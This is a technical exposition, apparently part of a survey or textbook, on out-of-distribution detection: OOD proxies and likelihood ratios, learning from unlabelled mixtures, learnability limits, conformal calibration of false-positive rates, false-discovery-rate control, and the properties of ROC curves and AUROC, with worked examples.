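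Their analysis does explain why comparing two models helps. Suppose the score is log r(x) − log p_in(x), where r is a second density. When we average this score over outliers from Q, the entropy of Q cancels, leaving KL(Q‖p_in) − KL(Q‖r). Outliers therefore score high on average if r fits them better than p_in does, however simple the outliers are.

### Proxies for the missing distribution

Zhang and Wischik call the density used in place of p_out an OOD proxy, and show that many detectors are equivalent to likelihood ratios with different proxies. With OOD as the positive class, the score is p_proxy(x)/p_in(x). The simplest proxy is a constant. Others are designed to be closer to real outliers or to cancel what outliers have in common with ID data.

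One option is to use auxiliary data, a large collection of other images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one density model on ID images and another on general images, and used the ratio of the two densities as the score. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier used auxiliary images less directly, by training a single model to give ID images a higher density than auxiliary images by a set margin. They kept density as the score.

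Ren and colleagues instead tried to remove the effect of an image's background, which can dominate its density. They assumed that the density is a product of independent factors for the subject and the background. They trained the proxy on ID images with random alterations meant to destroy the subject and preserve the background. If the background factor is about the same in both models, it cancels in p_proxy(x)/p_in(x), leaving the ratio of the subject factors.

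Serrà and colleagues used compressed size. Let L(x) be the number of bits that a general-purpose image compressor needs to store x. The proxy gives x a probability proportional to 2 to the power −L(x), so the logarithm of the ratio to base 2 is, up to a constant,

−log₂ p_in(x) − L(x).

The first term is the number of bits it would take to encode the image with a code based on the ID model. An image therefore scores high if the ID model needs many more bits than the compressor. An image of a house number takes few bits to encode either way, so its simplicity no longer makes it look normal.

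A proxy can also come from the ID images. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh trained a second model that uses only a small neighbourhood of each pixel, and assumed that p_in is proportional to a local factor times a non-local one. The ratio of the local model to p_in is then proportional to one over the non-local factor. This ratio is the score, and it is high for images whose large-scale structure is unusual, even if their textures are ordinary.

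These methods largely fixed the original failure. In the results collected in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 91.2% with the background proxy, 96.9% with the local one, about 94% with models of general images, and between 75.4% and 95.0% with compressed size, depending on the compressor and the density model. But house numbers were the known problem case, and with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the same models of general images reached only 64% to 67%.

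### How much the choice of proxy matters

Zhang and colleagues' class-ratio experiment is useful because it changes the proxy and keeps the rest of the method the same. They trained a network to tell ID images from proxy images, with equal weight on both groups, without modeling either density. If q(x) is the network's probability that x is a proxy image, then q(x)/(1 − q(x)) estimates p_proxy(x)/p_in(x).

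They compared two proxies. The first was random crops of the ID images, enlarged to full size, which keep local texture but lose the overall layout. The second was 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, without the classes that appear in several of the test datasets. They added slight noise to all images so that the network could not separate the groups too easily. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs.

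| ID data | OOD data | Proxy: crops of ID images | Proxy: Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 37.0 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 58.3 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 95.0 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 38.5 | 90.5 |

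With CIFAR-10 as ID, changing the proxy moved the AUROC on scenes by 60 points, from worse than guessing to nearly perfect. Testing only on house numbers would have shown no difference. Tiny Images was the better proxy in most rows, but with CIFAR-100 as ID, the crops did better on house numbers and scenes, by more than ten points on each. Neither proxy was best against all outliers, as expected when there is no uniformly most powerful test.

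A proxy can help even when it doesn't look much like the outliers. Lin and Gu worked with short requests to software assistants, where the outliers were kinds of requests that the classifier had not learned. Their baseline score was the distance from an input's features to its tenth-nearest training example. They subtracted half the corresponding distance to Wikipedia text, so inputs closer to that text scored higher. The AUROC rose on all four datasets, from 94.4% to 98.0% on one and by about a percentage point or less on the others.

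### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

A system in use already receives its real outliers, mixed with ordinary inputs and without labels. Blanchard and colleagues show that such a mixture can take the place of a proxy. Their argument rests on the identity from the previous section, where π is the share of OOD inputs in the mixture and p_mix its density:

p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π·p_out(x)/p_in(x).

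If π is above zero, the best test of the mixture against p_in is therefore also the best test of p_out against p_in, at every α.

In practice, a developer trains a classifier to tell m ID inputs from n unlabelled ones. If q(x) is the probability that x belongs to the unlabelled group, Bayes' theorem gives

q(x)/(1 − q(x)) = (n/m)·p_mix(x)/p_in(x).

With enough data and a good classifier, q(x) therefore ranks inputs optimally. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, solve the two equations for the likelihood ratio itself, which, unlike ranking by q(x), requires an estimate of π.

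The method can find outliers that look ordinary individually. In the narrow normal example with π = 0.1, p_mix/p_in is 1.9 at x = 0 and 0.9 far from it. One value near zero is unremarkable, but the system receives almost twice as many such values as p_in would produce.

The result depends on three conditions. The ID part of the mixture must come from the same p_in as the labelled ID data, or the classifier will learn to distinguish the two sets of ID data. Future outliers must come from the same p_out as those in the mixture, so the guarantee does not cover new kinds of outlier. An FPR of exactly α must also be achievable, which may require randomising at ties.

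The sample also has to contain outliers, preferably many. If π = 0, the classifier is trained to separate p_in from itself and learns nothing. Blanchard and colleagues add a few artificial points spread uniformly over the input space, so that the detector flags inputs where p_in is low if there are no real outliers.

Errors matter more when π is small. Suppose the detector's FPR is ε above α, and its miss rate on the mixture is λ above the best possible. Blanchard and colleagues prove that its miss rate on real outliers is at most (λ + (1 − π)·ε)/π above the best possible. If λ and ε are both 0.1 percentage points, the bound is about 2 points at π = 0.1 and about 20 points at π = 0.01.

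Estimating π is harder than ranking inputs because the data do not determine it. A mixture with 10% house numbers is identical to one with 20% outliers, half of them house numbers and half ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share of outliers that can explain the mixture. This equals the true share only if p_out is "proper", meaning that it contains no portion of p_in. Even then, without further assumptions, a finite sample can give a useful lower limit for π but no useful upper limit, so it can provide evidence that outliers are present but cannot rule them out.

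### What ID data alone can teach

Most detectors are trained only on ID data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when that is enough. They fix a set of possible pairs (p_in, p_out) and a set of detectors an algorithm may choose from. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n labelled ID examples, comes close to the lowest average loss any of these detectors can achieve, for every possible pair, with a gap that shrinks to zero as n grows. The loss also counts assigning ID examples to the wrong class.

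When every pair of ID and OOD distributions is possible, detection is not learnable if two detectors in the set divide inputs into ID and OOD differently. The same holds for AUROC if two scores in the set rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

In the normal example, an algorithm that sees only data from N(0,1) cannot know whether the outliers will come from N(2,1) or N(−2,1). If the two kinds of error count equally, the best detector for either case alone has an average error of 0.159. The best single detector for both cases flags values beyond about ±1.34 and has an average error of 0.217. Any detector the algorithm returns will therefore have an average error of at least 0.217 in one of the two cases, however much ID data the algorithm sees.

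Even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if three conditions hold: every input is flagged by at least one detector in the set, some detectors accept infinitely many inputs, and the set has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. They prove a similar result for AUROC when the number of possible inputs is large compared with the VC dimension of the comparisons that the scores can produce.

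*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result. It shows that detection is still not learnable in general, even if any detector is allowed and the number of examples needed can depend on the particular pair of distributions. So although a nearly perfect detector always exists under the stricter definition of OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ID data may not be enough to find it.

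Theorem 3 of Franc and colleagues covers systems that both classify inputs and decide which to reject, with a limit on the share of ID inputs rejected. They require an algorithm, given enough ID examples, to almost always get as close as desired to the best system, for every p_in, every p_out and every OOD prior. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the permitted systems include two with different rejection rules, and conclude that attempts to learn the task from ID data alone are "futile" without assumptions about the distributions.

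These results all concern guarantees that hold for every pair of p_in and p_out in a very large set, and detection can be learnable when the set is smaller. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this for outliers that always lie more than some fixed distance τ from anything p_in can produce. Their algorithm amounts to accepting every input within τ of a training example. This is close to what nearest-neighbour detectors do, though covering the ID data this way can take an enormous number of examples in high dimensions. Detection is also learnable if ID and OOD inputs do not overlap and one of the two densities is sufficiently smooth. Fang and colleagues consider the case of finitely many possible ID distributions. Their condition for learnability is that, for each one, a single detector must come close to the lowest possible loss on the ID data and on every p_out that could accompany it.

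The theorems are consistent with good benchmark results, but they imply that those results depend on some property of the outliers that cannot be learned from ID data.

### Does a proxy assume away the problem?

One objection to proxies is that they replace the unknown outliers we want to detect with known ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then guarantees the best test only against the proxy. If the designer chooses N(2,1) as the proxy and the real outliers come from N(−2,1), the test that is optimal for the proxy misses almost all of them.

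Every score implies a proxy outlier distribution, whether or not its designer chose one. For any score s(x), let g be any positive, increasing function for which g(s(x)) has a finite average over ID inputs. A proxy with density proportional to g(s(x))·p_in(x) has a likelihood ratio proportional to g(s(x)). This ratio ranks inputs exactly as s(x) does, so s is an optimal score against that proxy.

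Zhang and Wischik derive the proxy for detectors that flag inputs when the classifier's predicted probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread over many classes. If g is the exponential function, the proxy is p_in(x) multiplied by the exponential of the entropy. For ten classes, this factor lies between 1 and 10. The implied outliers are therefore CIFAR-10 photographs, with the most ambiguous weighted up to ten times as heavily as the clearest. The proxy excludes inputs that p_in never produces. Such a detector may still catch house numbers, but only if the classifier's predictions for them have high entropy. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that such scores confuse ambiguous ID images with OOD ones.

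The reply shows that nobody can avoid making an assumption about outliers, but not that any particular assumption is good. The implied proxy isn't even unique, since each choice of g gives a different proxy with the same ranking. With an explicit proxy, a developer can at least look at the pictures in Tiny Images and judge whether the system is likely to encounter anything similar.

It is still unclear how well a proxy works against outliers it does not resemble. Zhang and Wischik suspect that auxiliary images do well on benchmarks because they resemble the test outliers or come from overlapping domains. If so, the high AUROCs for Tiny Images partly reflect how researchers chose the test datasets. A fairer test would use kinds of outlier that did not influence the choice of proxy, although whoever picked them would still be guessing what the system will encounter.

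A bad proxy reduces the TPR, but it need not affect the FPR, which does not depend on where the real outliers lie.

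## Keeping the false-positive rate at its promised level

The Neyman–Pearson test requires an FPR of at most α. Since the FPR does not depend on the outliers, a developer can meet this limit using ID data alone, even with a poor score. If a density model fits p_in poorly, the detector will miss more OOD inputs, but, as *The Signal in the Noise* points out, its FPR will not rise as long as the developer sets the threshold from ID data.

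In the normal example, p_in was known, so the threshold of 1.645 followed from α. In practice, the developer has only a sample from p_in. They set aside n ID inputs not used in training, called the calibration set, and put the threshold near the top of these inputs' scores. How near depends on whether they promise a false-positive rate on average over many calibration sets or for the one detector they deploy.

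### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value of an input x compares its score with the calibration scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, it flags x if s(x) is above the fifth-highest calibration score.

Suppose x is ID and comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top five with probability 5/100. This argument depends only on how the score orders inputs, so it holds for a likelihood ratio, a softmax probability or a useless score. Ties can only lower the probability that the detector flags x.

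The 1 in the numerator counts x itself. Without it, an input that outscored the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, even though an ID input outscores the whole set with probability 1/(n + 1). With it, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with α = 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration inputs to flag anything.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new ID input is equally likely. Independent draws from p_in satisfy this. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calls the resulting guarantee folklore and notes that it also holds for a score that changes over time, as long as the detector fixes the score before x arrives.

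The guarantee averages over the calibration set as well as the new input. If many developers each collect their own 99 calibration inputs, they will get different thresholds and therefore different true FPRs. These rates average 5%, but about 44% of the developers get a rate above 5%, and one in twenty gets a rate above 9%. With 9,999 calibration inputs each, nearly all the rates would be between 4.5% and 5.5%.

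The promised false-positive rate is also an average over all kinds of ID input. A CIFAR-10 detector that flags half of all trucks and no other ID images has an FPR of 5%, because trucks are a tenth of the photographs. Someone who mainly photographs trucks would see a much higher rate.

### A guarantee for a single detector

A company that deploys one detector may care more about that detector's FPR than about the average FPR over calibration sets it never collected. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that controlling the average is not enough when one type of error is much worse than the other, because it can leave about a 50% chance that the true rate exceeds α.

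Neyman–Pearson classification is the study of how to solve the constrained problem from samples. Kalan and Kpotufe's *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) lists 2005 work by Scott and Nowak among the field's founding papers. It also explains that when p_in is known only from a sample, researchers usually relax the limit from α to α plus a small slack that depends on the sample size. Tong, Feng and Li's method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) keeps the limit at α but allows a small probability δ that the true FPR exceeds it.

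Suppose the detector flags every input that scores above the r-th highest calibration score. Its true FPR exceeds α exactly when fewer than r calibration scores fall in the top α of the ID distribution. Each score falls there with probability α, independently of the others, so for continuous scores

P(true FPR > α) = P(B ≤ r − 1),

where B is a binomial count with n trials and success probability α. The developer picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ.

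The strictest choice is r = 1, which makes the highest calibration score the threshold. The true FPR then exceeds α only if all n scores fall outside the top α fraction of the score distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^n. For α = 0.05, this probability is 0.051 with 58 inputs and 0.048 with 59, so a developer who wants δ = 0.05 needs at least 59 calibration inputs. For the same δ, the minimum is 299 at α = 0.01 and roughly 3/α for small α.

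A small calibration set lowers TPR because it forces the threshold far above the ideal one. The table uses the normal example, with p_in = N(0,1), p_out = N(2,1) and α = δ = 0.05. The third column gives the median true FPR across calibration sets.

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Median true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest score | 1.2% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 39th-highest score | 3.9% | 0.59 |
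| 10,000 | 464th-highest score | 4.6% | 0.63 |
| p_in known exactly | 1.645 | 5.0% | 0.64 |

With 1,000 inputs, the conformal rule would use the 50th-highest score instead of the 39th. The difference is modest because a large calibration set removes most of the disadvantage of the stronger guarantee. Calibration also leaves less data for training, since the calibration inputs cannot help to train the score. Liu and colleagues hold out half of the data from the class whose error they want to limit. But they report that neural networks without this calibration may exceed the intended error level in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments.

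The 59 inputs must be independent, which is hard to achieve with video and other recordings. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied car detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, consecutive labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position. Fifty-nine such frames are much weaker evidence than 59 separate drives, so Patel and Jung count whole recordings. A limit of 1% then requires 299 recordings, more than the 150 in the nuScenes validation set.

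### What breaks the promise

Both guarantees assume that the calibration inputs come from the same distribution as the ID inputs the detector sees in use. This assumption fails if the developer calibrates on training data. For example, a detector might store its training inputs and score a new input by its distance to the nearest one. Each training input is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold set on these scores is zero, and the detector flags practically every new input. The effect is milder in most cases, but the threshold is still too low because a model usually fits its training data better than fresh data.

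Balachandran measured the FPR in 96 combinations of datasets and models, covering images, text and documents. With α = 0.10, the average FPR was 0.194 when thresholds were set on training data and 0.100 when they were set on held-out test data. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between the training and test data, mainly in how widely the features spread. Using the same training data to rescale the detector's features and set its thresholds may also have contributed. Balachandran also describes 0.194 as the average over only the runs with an FPR of at least 0.12, so the average over all runs may be lower.

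A developer can also calculate the threshold from a model of p_in, without using ID data. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) did this in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* with probabilistic circuits, density models that allow many probabilities to be computed exactly. Their tests judge whole batches rather than single inputs. At α = 0.05, the five tests they compared had FPRs between 0.047 and 0.061 on batches of 1,000 generated by the model itself. On batches of real ID data from five tabular datasets, their own test had an FPR of 0.178, and the highest FPR among the other four was 0.807.

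Those tests were working as designed. The model differed slightly from p_in, and a batch of 1,000 inputs was large enough to reveal the difference. For single inputs from the same datasets, none of the tests had a false-positive rate above 0.050. On small images of handwritten digits, single-input rates ranged from 0.045 to 0.099. An imperfect model is therefore a much bigger problem for a detector that pools many inputs, which is also the kind that can detect small shifts.

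Calibrating on real data does not guarantee the promised error rate if those data come from a different distribution than the data the detector will be used on. *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies object detectors that mark things they cannot classify. Most of these marks fall on background, so the paper adds a filter to remove them. It limits the share of genuinely new objects that the filter removes by mistake, which is not an FPR in the sense used here, but the threshold is set in the same way. With a limit of 10%, the realised error was 6.4% and 7.5% on two object detectors and 22.6% on a third.

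Xiao and colleagues attribute the 22.6% to a mismatch between the calibration and test objects. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they replaced the filter's image features on the detector with the 6.4% error, the error rose to 24.8% at the same nominal limit. If the calibration and test objects had been exchangeable, changing the score should have had little effect on the error.

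Patel and Jung tested what happens when conditions change after calibration. They limited the share of wrong detections among those that the system accepts, averaged over frames. A threshold chosen in clear weather to keep this share below 0.10 gave 0.09 in clear weather and 0.17 in rain. The fraction of correct detections that it accepted was almost the same in both conditions, as was the fraction of wrong ones. But in rain, wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections and were spread differently over the frames. A limit on the FPR would have held despite this change in the mix of inputs.

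The false-positive rate may not stay at its promised level if the scores themselves shift. When Patel and Jung moved a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI, another set of driving recordings with its own trained detector, it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. The score ranked detections better on KITTI, where the AUROC was 0.905 rather than 0.749, but its values were lower, so the old threshold was in the wrong place.

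These results treat frames as independent. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead, they had too few to tell whether any transfer broke its limit. The LiDAR study is good evidence of how a threshold can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Recalibrating on the inputs in use

If the ID data have changed, the natural remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs. But these have no labels, and some of them may be OOD. Balachandran's method allows for this by limiting the share of the whole stream that the detector flags. Even if every flag were a false alarm, the FPR could not exceed

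share of the stream flagged / (1 − π).

Flagging at most α(1 − π) of the stream therefore keeps the FPR within α, whatever the outliers look like. Since π is unknown, the method substitutes an upper estimate and adds a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 test runs with noticeable drift and α = 0.10, the average FPR was 0.042 and no run exceeded 0.10. The detector kept a median of 67% of the TPR that a threshold set on held-out test data would have given.

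Estimating π requires its own assumption, and Balachandran proves that every method needs one. Suppose the stream starts to contain more inputs that resemble the highest-scoring 10% of the old ID data. The ID distribution may have drifted, or outliers that look exactly like those ID inputs may have arrived. Either change would produce the same unlabelled stream, so the detector has to respond to both the same way.

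If the ID data have drifted, keeping the FPR within α means flagging at most a share α of the stream. If outliers have arrived, they make up a share π of the stream, and the ID inputs that look like them make up α(1 − π). The detector must flag both groups at the same rate, so its TPR is at most

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

For α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, this is 0.69. Real outliers are usually easier to distinguish than these, so a method may do better than this limit on a particular dataset, but it can't guarantee that it will.

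Some detectors learn from the stream by storing the inputs that look most OOD as examples of outliers. If outliers are rare and arrive in bursts, many batches contain none, and the detector stores ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then look more OOD to the detector, so it stores more of them. In Balachandran's experiments, more than 90% of the stored "outliers" ended up being ID inputs, and the FPR drifted both above and below α. Balachandran's alternative keeps a fixed set of held-out ID inputs for calibration and never lets the stored examples influence which inputs are stored next. Its average FPR was 0.056 at α = 0.10.

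### Many inputs at once

A detector can stay at its promised false-positive rate and still raise more false alarms than its users can handle. If it receives 10,000 ID inputs a day at an FPR of 0.05, it raises about 500 false alarms a day. The limit applies to each input separately, so the number of false alarms grows with the number of ID inputs.

One alternative is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false alarms, counted as zero when there are no flags. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) recommends this when a system examines thousands of inputs together, to balance finding true outliers against reporting false ones.

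Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard procedure in 1995. To keep the FDR within q for a batch of m inputs:

- sort the p-values from smallest to largest;
- find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m;
- flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

If all m inputs were ID, about m·t of them would have p-values below a threshold t. The procedure uses the largest t for which m·t is at most a fraction q of the number of inputs flagged. This threshold rises as the batch contains more outliers.

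The table compares this with a fixed FPR for a batch of 10,000 inputs in the normal example, assuming exact p-values. The counts are approximate averages.

| OOD inputs in the batch | Rule | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | FPR of 0.05 | 639 | 450 |
| 1,000 | FDR of at most 0.10 | 197 | 20 |
| 100 | FPR of 0.05 | 64 | 495 |
| 100 | FDR of at most 0.10 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

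FDR control makes the flags trustworthy, but in this example it misses almost all of the 100 outliers among the 10,000 inputs. The two distributions overlap too much for the detector to flag many outliers without also raising many false alarms. Whether missing them is better than raising 495 false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does.

The difference is greatest on a day without outliers. Every flag is then false, so the FDR equals the probability of raising any flag. With q = 0.10, at least nine such days in ten have no false alarms, whereas the fixed FPR produces about 500 a day.

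This procedure can use conformal p-values. The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they share one calibration set, but Sun and colleagues cite work that obtains finite-sample guarantees with them, including a 2023 paper by Bates and colleagues. The calibration set has to be much larger than for a single test, though. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so for m = 10,000 and q = 0.10 the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 100. To be able to flag just one, it would need at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

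These guarantees also require the calibration and ID test inputs to be exchangeable as a group, so a developer cannot simply flag inputs more readily when they arrive at suspicious times or places. Doing so would help when, for example, attacks on a computer network cluster in certain hours. Sun and colleagues do this by dividing each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem more common. They then pair every test input with a held-out ID input and give both the same weight.

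If the test input in a pair is ID, it is as likely as the held-out input to look more suspicious. The number of pairs in which the held-out input looks more suspicious therefore estimates the number of false alarms, and the method uses that estimate to choose its threshold. The weights can depend on the test data, as long as swapping the two inputs in a pair would not change the weights. In addition to the calibration set, the method needs another set of held-out ID inputs as large as the test batch.

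## The ROC curve and the area under it

The Neyman–Pearson test gives the highest possible TPR at one chosen α. If we plot that TPR against α for every α from 0 to 1, we get the ROC curve of the best possible detector. Probability for Data Science's *ROC and Precision-Recall Curve* introduces the curve this way. In the normal example, with p_in = N(0,1) and p_out = N(2,1), the curve passes through the operating points (0.01, 0.37), (0.05, 0.64), (0.10, 0.76) and (0.16, 0.84), which we have already calculated. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything.

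Every other score has an ROC curve too. We draw it by lowering the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest and plotting the operating point at each step. A detector that flags inputs at random has the same TPR as FPR, so its curve is the diagonal. A perfect detector's curve runs up the left edge to (0, 1) and then along the top.

The curve comes from signal detection theory. In 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out that the best receiver for deciding whether a noisy observation contains a signal computes the likelihood ratio (*Theory of signal detectability*). They did this work at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets extended it to human perception, the subject of their 1966 book (Acoustics Today, 2021). Medical researchers took up ROC curves in the 1970s and 1980s to assess diagnostic tests (Wixted,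 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*), and the curves are now standard in machine learning. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, counted nearly 8,000 papers that used them in 2017, up from fewer than 50 a year before 1991.

### The shape of the best curve

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector has a higher TPR than the likelihood-ratio test at the same FPR. The test's ROC curve therefore lies on or above every other detector's curve, including the diagonal.

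The ratio test's ROC curve is also concave, so a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* proves this by mixing two ratio tests, with FPRs α1 and α2. For each input, the mixture uses the first test with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w. Its FPR is w·α1 + (1 − w)·α2, and its TPR is the same weighted average of the two TPRs, so its operating point lies on the straight line between theirs. The ratio test with the same FPR as the mixture must have at least the mixture's TPR, so the curve is on or above the line.

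The slope of the curve at any point equals the threshold k on the likelihood ratio there, because lowering k slightly raises the TPR by about k times as much as it raises the FPR. In the normal example the slope falls from 3.63 at an FPR of 0.05 to 1 at 0.16 and 0.14 at 0.50, so equal increases in FPR add less and less TPR.

For example, the yes-or-no feature from the discussion of ties is present in 20% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, so its ROC curve consists of two straight lines, from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and from there to (1, 1). Their slopes are 2 and 0.75, which are the two values of the likelihood ratio. The randomised test at α = 0.05 gives the point (0.05, 0.10), a quarter of the way along the first line.

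### Dents and the convex hull

For a score other than the likelihood ratio, the slope of the ROC curve at a threshold is the density of that score value among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when this quotient never falls as the score rises, so the curve has a dent wherever the quotient falls.

Suppose p_in is N(0,1) and the outliers are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. If the score is x itself, a threshold of −2 flags 97.7% of ID inputs but only 93.3% of OOD inputs, which is worse than guessing. Because the outliers are more spread out, very low values also suggest an outlier, but this detector passes them. The likelihood ratio is high at both ends, so using it as the score solves the problem. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) notes a common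 belief in applied work that a concave curve requires some score along which the likelihood ratio only rises. In this example, the ratio falls and then rises as x increases, yet the ROC curve for the ratio is still concave.

Omar and Ivrissimtzis (2019), in *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers*, report that the measured curves of machine-learning classifiers quite often have a dent near one end, where they fall below the diagonal. They studied classifiers that tell live faces from photographs held up to a camera.

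The mixing trick that proved concavity can also repair a dent in an ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett (2001) show in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that randomising between two operating points reaches any point on the line segment between them, whether the two points come from one detector or two. Suppose detector A runs at (0.05, 0.60) and detector C at (0.30, 0.90). Using C's decision for a random 40% of inputs and A's for the rest gives an FPR of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15 and a TPR of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72.

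The ROC convex hull is the upper edge of all the points reachable in this way. A third detector B, at (0.15, 0.70), lies below it. A catches fewer outliers than B, and C raises more false alarms, so neither alone beats B on both error rates, but the mixture of A and C has the same FPR as B and a higher TPR.

Gneiting and Vogel describe another repair, which does not treat identical inputs differently. Their algorithm gives all the scores within a dent the same value, so that no threshold can be placed there. They also quote Pesce and colleagues, who called using a dented score directly "irrational" in a 2010 medical paper. That seems fair if the dent is real, but a dent in a measured curve may be only noise. Two detectors together can also do better than the hull. The random choice between A and C ignores the input, whereas a likelihood ratio computed from both scores would use their joint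 information about it.

### The area as a ranking probability

A small example shows why the AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ID input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives this curve:

| Lowest score flagged | ID flagged | OOD flagged | FPR | TPR |
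|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The curve moves right only when the threshold passes an ID score. Each move adds a column 1/3 wide to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of OOD inputs that score above that ID input. The heights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1, so the area is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 7/9, or about 0.78. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the OOD input scores higher in seven of the nine pairs of one ID and one OOD input.

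The same argument holds for any number of inputs, and for continuous distributions the sum becomes an integral. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, credit the result to Green and Swets, in whose experiments subjects chose which of two stimuli contained the signal. The share of correct choices estimates the area. Hanley and McNeil also note that the proof requires no assumptions about the shapes of the two distributions.

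A tied pair counts as half. If the lowest OOD score in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would tie with an ID score, and the area would be 7.5/9, or 0.83. On the curve, the threshold passes both inputs at once, which produces a sloping line instead of a step. Provost and Fawcett warn that software must process all inputs with the same score together. If it processes them one by one, their order in the file can make the curve look better or worse than it is.

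In the normal example, the difference between a random OOD value and a random ID value has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. The two-sided detector, which scores an input by its distance from zero, has an AUROC of about 0.86 on the same data.

Reversing a score changes its AUROC from A to 1 − A. A detector with an AUROC of 0.06, such as the low-density score on narrow outliers, therefore separates the groups as well as one with an AUROC of 0.94. But the developer has to know that the score needs reversing, and cannot learn this from ID data alone.

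If the score is the true likelihood ratio, ID data are enough to calculate the whole curve. The share of OOD inputs with a ratio near r is r times the share of ID inputs with that ratio, so the ID distribution of the ratio determines the OOD one, except for outliers where p_in is zero. Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, derive the area directly:

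AUROC = 1 − ½·E_in[min(R, R′)],

where R and R′ are the likelihood ratios of two independent ID inputs. For the yes-or-no feature, the smaller ratio is 2 if both inputs have the feature, with probability 0.04, and 0.75 otherwise. Its average is 0.80, so the AUROC is 0.60. The formula does not help with an ordinary detector score, which may rank inputs well without being a likelihood ratio.

### Changes that leave the curve alone

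The curve depends only on how the score orders ID and OOD inputs, so three things that matter in use do not affect it. Each omission helps when researchers compare detectors before anyone knows where the detectors will be used.

The ROC curve does not depend on the scale of the score, since a strictly increasing transformation changes no ranking. We can therefore use it to compare a detector whose score is a probability with one whose score is a distance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even though there is no natural conversion between the two. However, a good curve does not show that the scores are usable as probabilities or likelihood ratios, which the cost and Bayesian forms of the problem require.

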